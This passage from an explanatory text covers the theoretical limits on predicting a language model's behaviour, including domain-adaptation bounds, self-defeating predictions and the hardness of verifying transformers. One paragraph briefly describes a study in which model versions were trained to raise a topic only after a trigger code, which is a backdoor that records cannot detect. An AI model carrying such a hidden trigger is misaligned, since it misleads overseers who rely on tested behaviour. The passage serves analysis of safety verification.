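Better training may remove many of the failures described so far, but some limits don't depend on the training method. A model's behaviour on some prompts doesn't determine what it will do on others, a prediction can change the behaviour it describes, and predicting a response can take as much computation as producing it.

### What records leave open

Suppose that two sets of weights, θ and θ′, give the same response to every prompt in a training set, but on some other prompt the model with θ refuses and the model with θ′ complies. A predictor trained only on those prompts and responses has the same information in both cases, so it must make the same prediction about both models and will be wrong about one of them. If it instead guesses at random, predicting a refusal with probability r, it is right about θ with probability r and about θ′ with probability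 1 − r, so for at least one of them its chance of being right is no more than half.

Such pairs are easy to build. Goel and colleagues trained versions of a model to bring up a topic only after a particular code, and records without the code would hardly distinguish such a version from the original. But the argument depends on both sets of weights being real possibilities. If ordinary training almost never produces θ′, predictions based on θ will almost always be right, though they still aren't guaranteed to be.

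*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considers three assumptions: the training and test inputs have similar distributions, some single predictor does well on both, and the right answer for each input stays the same (covariate shift). It proves that if either of the first two fails, the remaining assumptions don't guarantee success for any learning method that has no correct answers from the test distribution. In self-prediction, the covariate shift assumption holds automatically while the model's weights stay fixed, but it offers little protection on its own.

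### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a predictor can do on new data. Let H be the set of yes-or-no predictors that the training could produce, and h the one it does produce. If ε_S(h) is the error rate of h on the training distribution S, and ε_T(h) its error rate on the test distribution T, then

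ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

The middle term, ½d(S, T), measures how much the two distributions differ for predictors in H. Any two of these predictors disagree on some fraction of training questions and some fraction of test questions, and the term is the largest difference between those fractions for any pair. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and can be as high as 1. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single predictor in H can achieve. If λ is large, no predictor in H does well on both distributions.

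The proof is short. Let h* be the predictor that achieves λ.

1. On test questions, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree.
2. They disagree on test questions at most ½d more often than on training questions.
3. On training questions, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound.

In the earlier example with even numbers, fine-tuning changed 40 of every 100 answers while the prompts stayed the same, so ½d is 0. On each changed question, a predictor that ignores the weights is wrong about at least one of the two models, so λ is at least 0.40. The predictor that learned from records had an error of 0.10 on the old model. If λ is exactly 0.40, the bound on its error for the new model is 0.50, and the actual error was 0.42.

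For new prompts and unchanged weights, λ may be small, but the middle term, ½d, can be large. If H is flexible enough to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, it probably contains two predictors that agree on every training question and disagree on every test question. Then ½d is 1 and the bound allows any error rate. Large neural networks are very flexible, so the bound is unlikely to give them a useful guarantee on prompts they can recognise as different. The bound is only an upper limit, so the real error may be much lower.

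Researchers can estimate d from the prompts alone, so they could do so even for situations too dangerous to stage. But λ includes errors on test questions, and measuring those requires the answers that are missing. Estimating d from m prompts of each kind also adds

4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m)

to the bound, where v is the VC dimension (a measure of how many patterns of answers H can fit) and 1 − δ is the desired confidence. With v = 1,000, a million prompts of each kind and 95 per cent confidence, this adds 0.68. For a large language model, v would be far higher.

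### What the weights settle

The weights and the prompt together fix the probability of every response. A predictor that uses the weights can therefore give different answers about θ and θ′ even if the records are consistent with both, so the argument from records doesn't apply to it. The simplest way to predict from the weights is to run the model.

A model predicting its own behaviour always has the weights that produce that behaviour, but it may not use them to simulate itself. It may instead rely on learned regularities, which can give the same answers as self-simulation to every training question and different answers elsewhere, so the training records don't determine which method the model has learned. In *Introspective Coupling*, training on the same recorded explanations produced a model that described either its current behaviour or its old behaviour, depending on whether the training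 penalised drift. Researchers can find evidence of which method a model uses by examining its computation, but only for the prompts they examine.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

Someone could ask a model whether it will answer "yes" or "no" to the next prompt, then include its prediction in that prompt with an instruction to give the opposite answer. If the model follows the instruction, its prediction will be wrong whichever answer it predicted.

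*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) analyses the case of a system instructed to do the opposite of any prediction it receives. A correct prediction P has to equal the action A, but the instruction makes A equal to not-P, so no prediction the system receives can be correct. More knowledge or computing power doesn't help. The problem doesn't depend on free will either, since a trivial computer program can do the opposite of whatever it receives. An outside observer who doesn't reveal their prediction can still be right. If the model always predicts "yes", the observer can correctly predict that it will answer "no".

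A probability can sometimes be correct where a yes-or-no prediction can't. Suppose that when the model announces a probability p of answering "yes", its actual chance of doing so becomes 0.8 − 0.5p. Announcing 80 per cent makes the chance 40 per cent, and announcing 40 per cent makes it 60. The announcement is correct if

p = 0.8 − 0.5p,

which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that a self-consistent probability always exists if the chance varies continuously with the announcement. It is the only one if the chance never moves by more than some fixed fraction, below 1, of the change in the announcement. In this example the fraction is a half. If the chance instead jumps at some threshold, there may be no self-consistent probability, just as repeated retraining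 may have no fixed point.

There may also be several self-consistent probabilities. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers react to the forecast. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be correct if published, so the choice of forecast partly determines what happens to the bank.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't necessarily produce a self-consistent prediction. Suppose that when a model predicts "yes" with probability p, the chance of "yes" becomes 0.4 + 0.5p. A prediction of 80 per cent is then correct and gives an average Brier score of 0.16. A prediction of 100 per cent is wrong, because it raises the chance only to 90 per cent, but the Brier score improves to 0.10 because the outcome is less random. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule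 under which only honest predictions get the best expected score when predictions don't influence outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes how this could arise without anyone intending it, for example if a model learns to choose among predictions by their expected score. It proposes competition between predictors as a remedy.

None of this affects the usual experiments, in which the model makes its prediction in one conversation and receives the prompt in another, without seeing the prediction. If its chance of answering "yes" is then 70 per cent whatever it predicted, 70 per cent is the right answer. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of forecasting Jupiter's position, which the forecaster's calculations affect only negligibly. The problem can return if predictions reach the model later through its memory or search results, or if developers train the model on them, which leads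 to the fixed-point problem described earlier.

Making the prediction in a separate conversation also doesn't help when a prompt tells the model to work out what it would have predicted and then do the opposite. Rummens and Cuypers discuss a similar case from the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which the predicted system calculates the prediction instead of being told it. Both conversations use the same weights, so the model could in principle reproduce in the second the prediction it made in the first. A model that could always do this would make its own predictions wrong, though another model might still predict it correctly. Few ordinary prompts have this form.

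### The cost of predicting

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that predicting a decision can take longer than making it. If one general method could correctly predict the yes-or-no decision of any program on any problem, and never took longer than the program itself, it could be used to build a program that it predicts wrongly. Programs and problems can both be numbered. Given a number k, the new program uses the method to predict what program k decides on problem k, then gives the opposite answer. The new program has a number too, say g. When it is given g, its answer is the opposite of the method's prediction, so the method is wrong. A general method that is always right must therefore sometimes take longer than the program it predicts.

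The argument is about a method that works for every program, and it shows only that some predictions take a lot of computation. Lloyd gives a counterexample from his own life. He used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time before ordering, and his wife always knew what he would choose. A model predicting itself needs to predict only one system, and usually only one property of its response.

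Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, under a common assumption about its numerical precision. Certain circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. If an idealised transformer can first write a number of tokens that grows polynomially with the length of the input, it can solve exactly the problems in PTIME, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but most researchers believe they do. If they do differ, a model can reach some answers through written reasoning that no transformer could reliably predict immediately.

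This result is about the hardest problems and inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't show that any particular prediction is impossible. In *Me, Myself, and π*, GPT-5.2's forecasts of the answers it gives after reasoning may even be an example of successful prediction that takes little compute, unless hedging explains the success.

### One response and every response

Running a model at temperature 0 shows how it will respond to one particular prompt. But many safety claims are about all prompts, such as "this model never helps anyone to forge a prescription". A single run can refute such a claim, but no feasible number of runs can prove it. After a million random prompts without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 3 in a million, but this bound does not apply to other kinds of prompt. Testing every prompt is impractical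 because, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for 256,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts has more than a million digits.

Analysing a model's weights isn't a dependable way to predict its behaviour without running it. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines how hard it is to decide whether any input makes a given transformer produce a given output. No algorithm can decide this in every case for the idealised networks that theorists usually study. Limiting the length of the input makes the question decidable but NP-complete or harder, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Limiting the precision of the arithmetic, as real computers do, also makes it decidable but still extremely hard.

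Sälzer and colleagues proved this for encoders, which classify a text, whereas chatbots continue one. The results also concern the worst case, so they don't rule out methods that can prove a claim about some networks but give no answer for others.

When a language model outputs "I would never do that", the claim covers every situation, and the model can't check them all before it answers. Even if the claim is true, the output doesn't prove it.

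### Guarantees that remain possible

Weaker guarantees are possible if one limits how far the test cases can differ from the training cases. Lin and colleagues, who study shifts in variables that a predictor can't observe, calculate the worst performance over a stated range of such shifts. In simplified form,

worst-case error = E + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

E is the estimated error after correcting for the differences the predictor can observe. σ measures how much the errors vary in ways these features don't explain, and ν is larger when test cases resemble only a few of the training cases. C_Y measures how much the hidden variables would add to explaining the errors, C_D measures how much they would add to explaining the shift, and ρ measures how closely those two effects are related.

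σ and ν can be estimated from the data, but ρ, C_Y and C_D have to be assumed, perhaps by comparison with observable variables. Suppose E is 0.20, σ is 0.4, ν is 1.5 and ρ is 0.5. If C_Y is 0.3 and C_D is 0.4, the worst-case error is about 24 per cent. Doubling C_Y and C_D raises it to about 34 per cent. A self-prediction could include a range of this kind and the assumptions behind it.

A predictor can also decline to answer. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) describes methods that compare labelled training data with unlabelled test inputs, then either reject the test set or accept it with an error bound that holds with high probability. For self-prediction, the unlabelled inputs would be prompts, and nobody would have to run the model on them. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks. However, the error bounds in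 both papers depend on λ, which nobody can measure without answers from the test set.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that methods that reject whole test sets may do so because of a tiny shift. Five strange prompts could then leave a user without predictions for a thousand. An alternative called PQ learning abstains on single inputs instead. It requires that the predictor rarely give a wrong answer on the test distribution and rarely abstain on the training distribution. It sets no limit on abstaining on the test distribution, so a predictor could meet both requirements by declining to answer every question about an unfamiliar situation. Its user would then at least know to find the answer some other way.

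A predictor that abstains on strange prompts can still be wrong when the model itself changes. If an update changes how the model responds to ordinary prompts, those prompts still look familiar, so a predictor that examines only the prompts can't detect the change. Its users would need to compare a sample of its predictions with the model's behaviour after every update.
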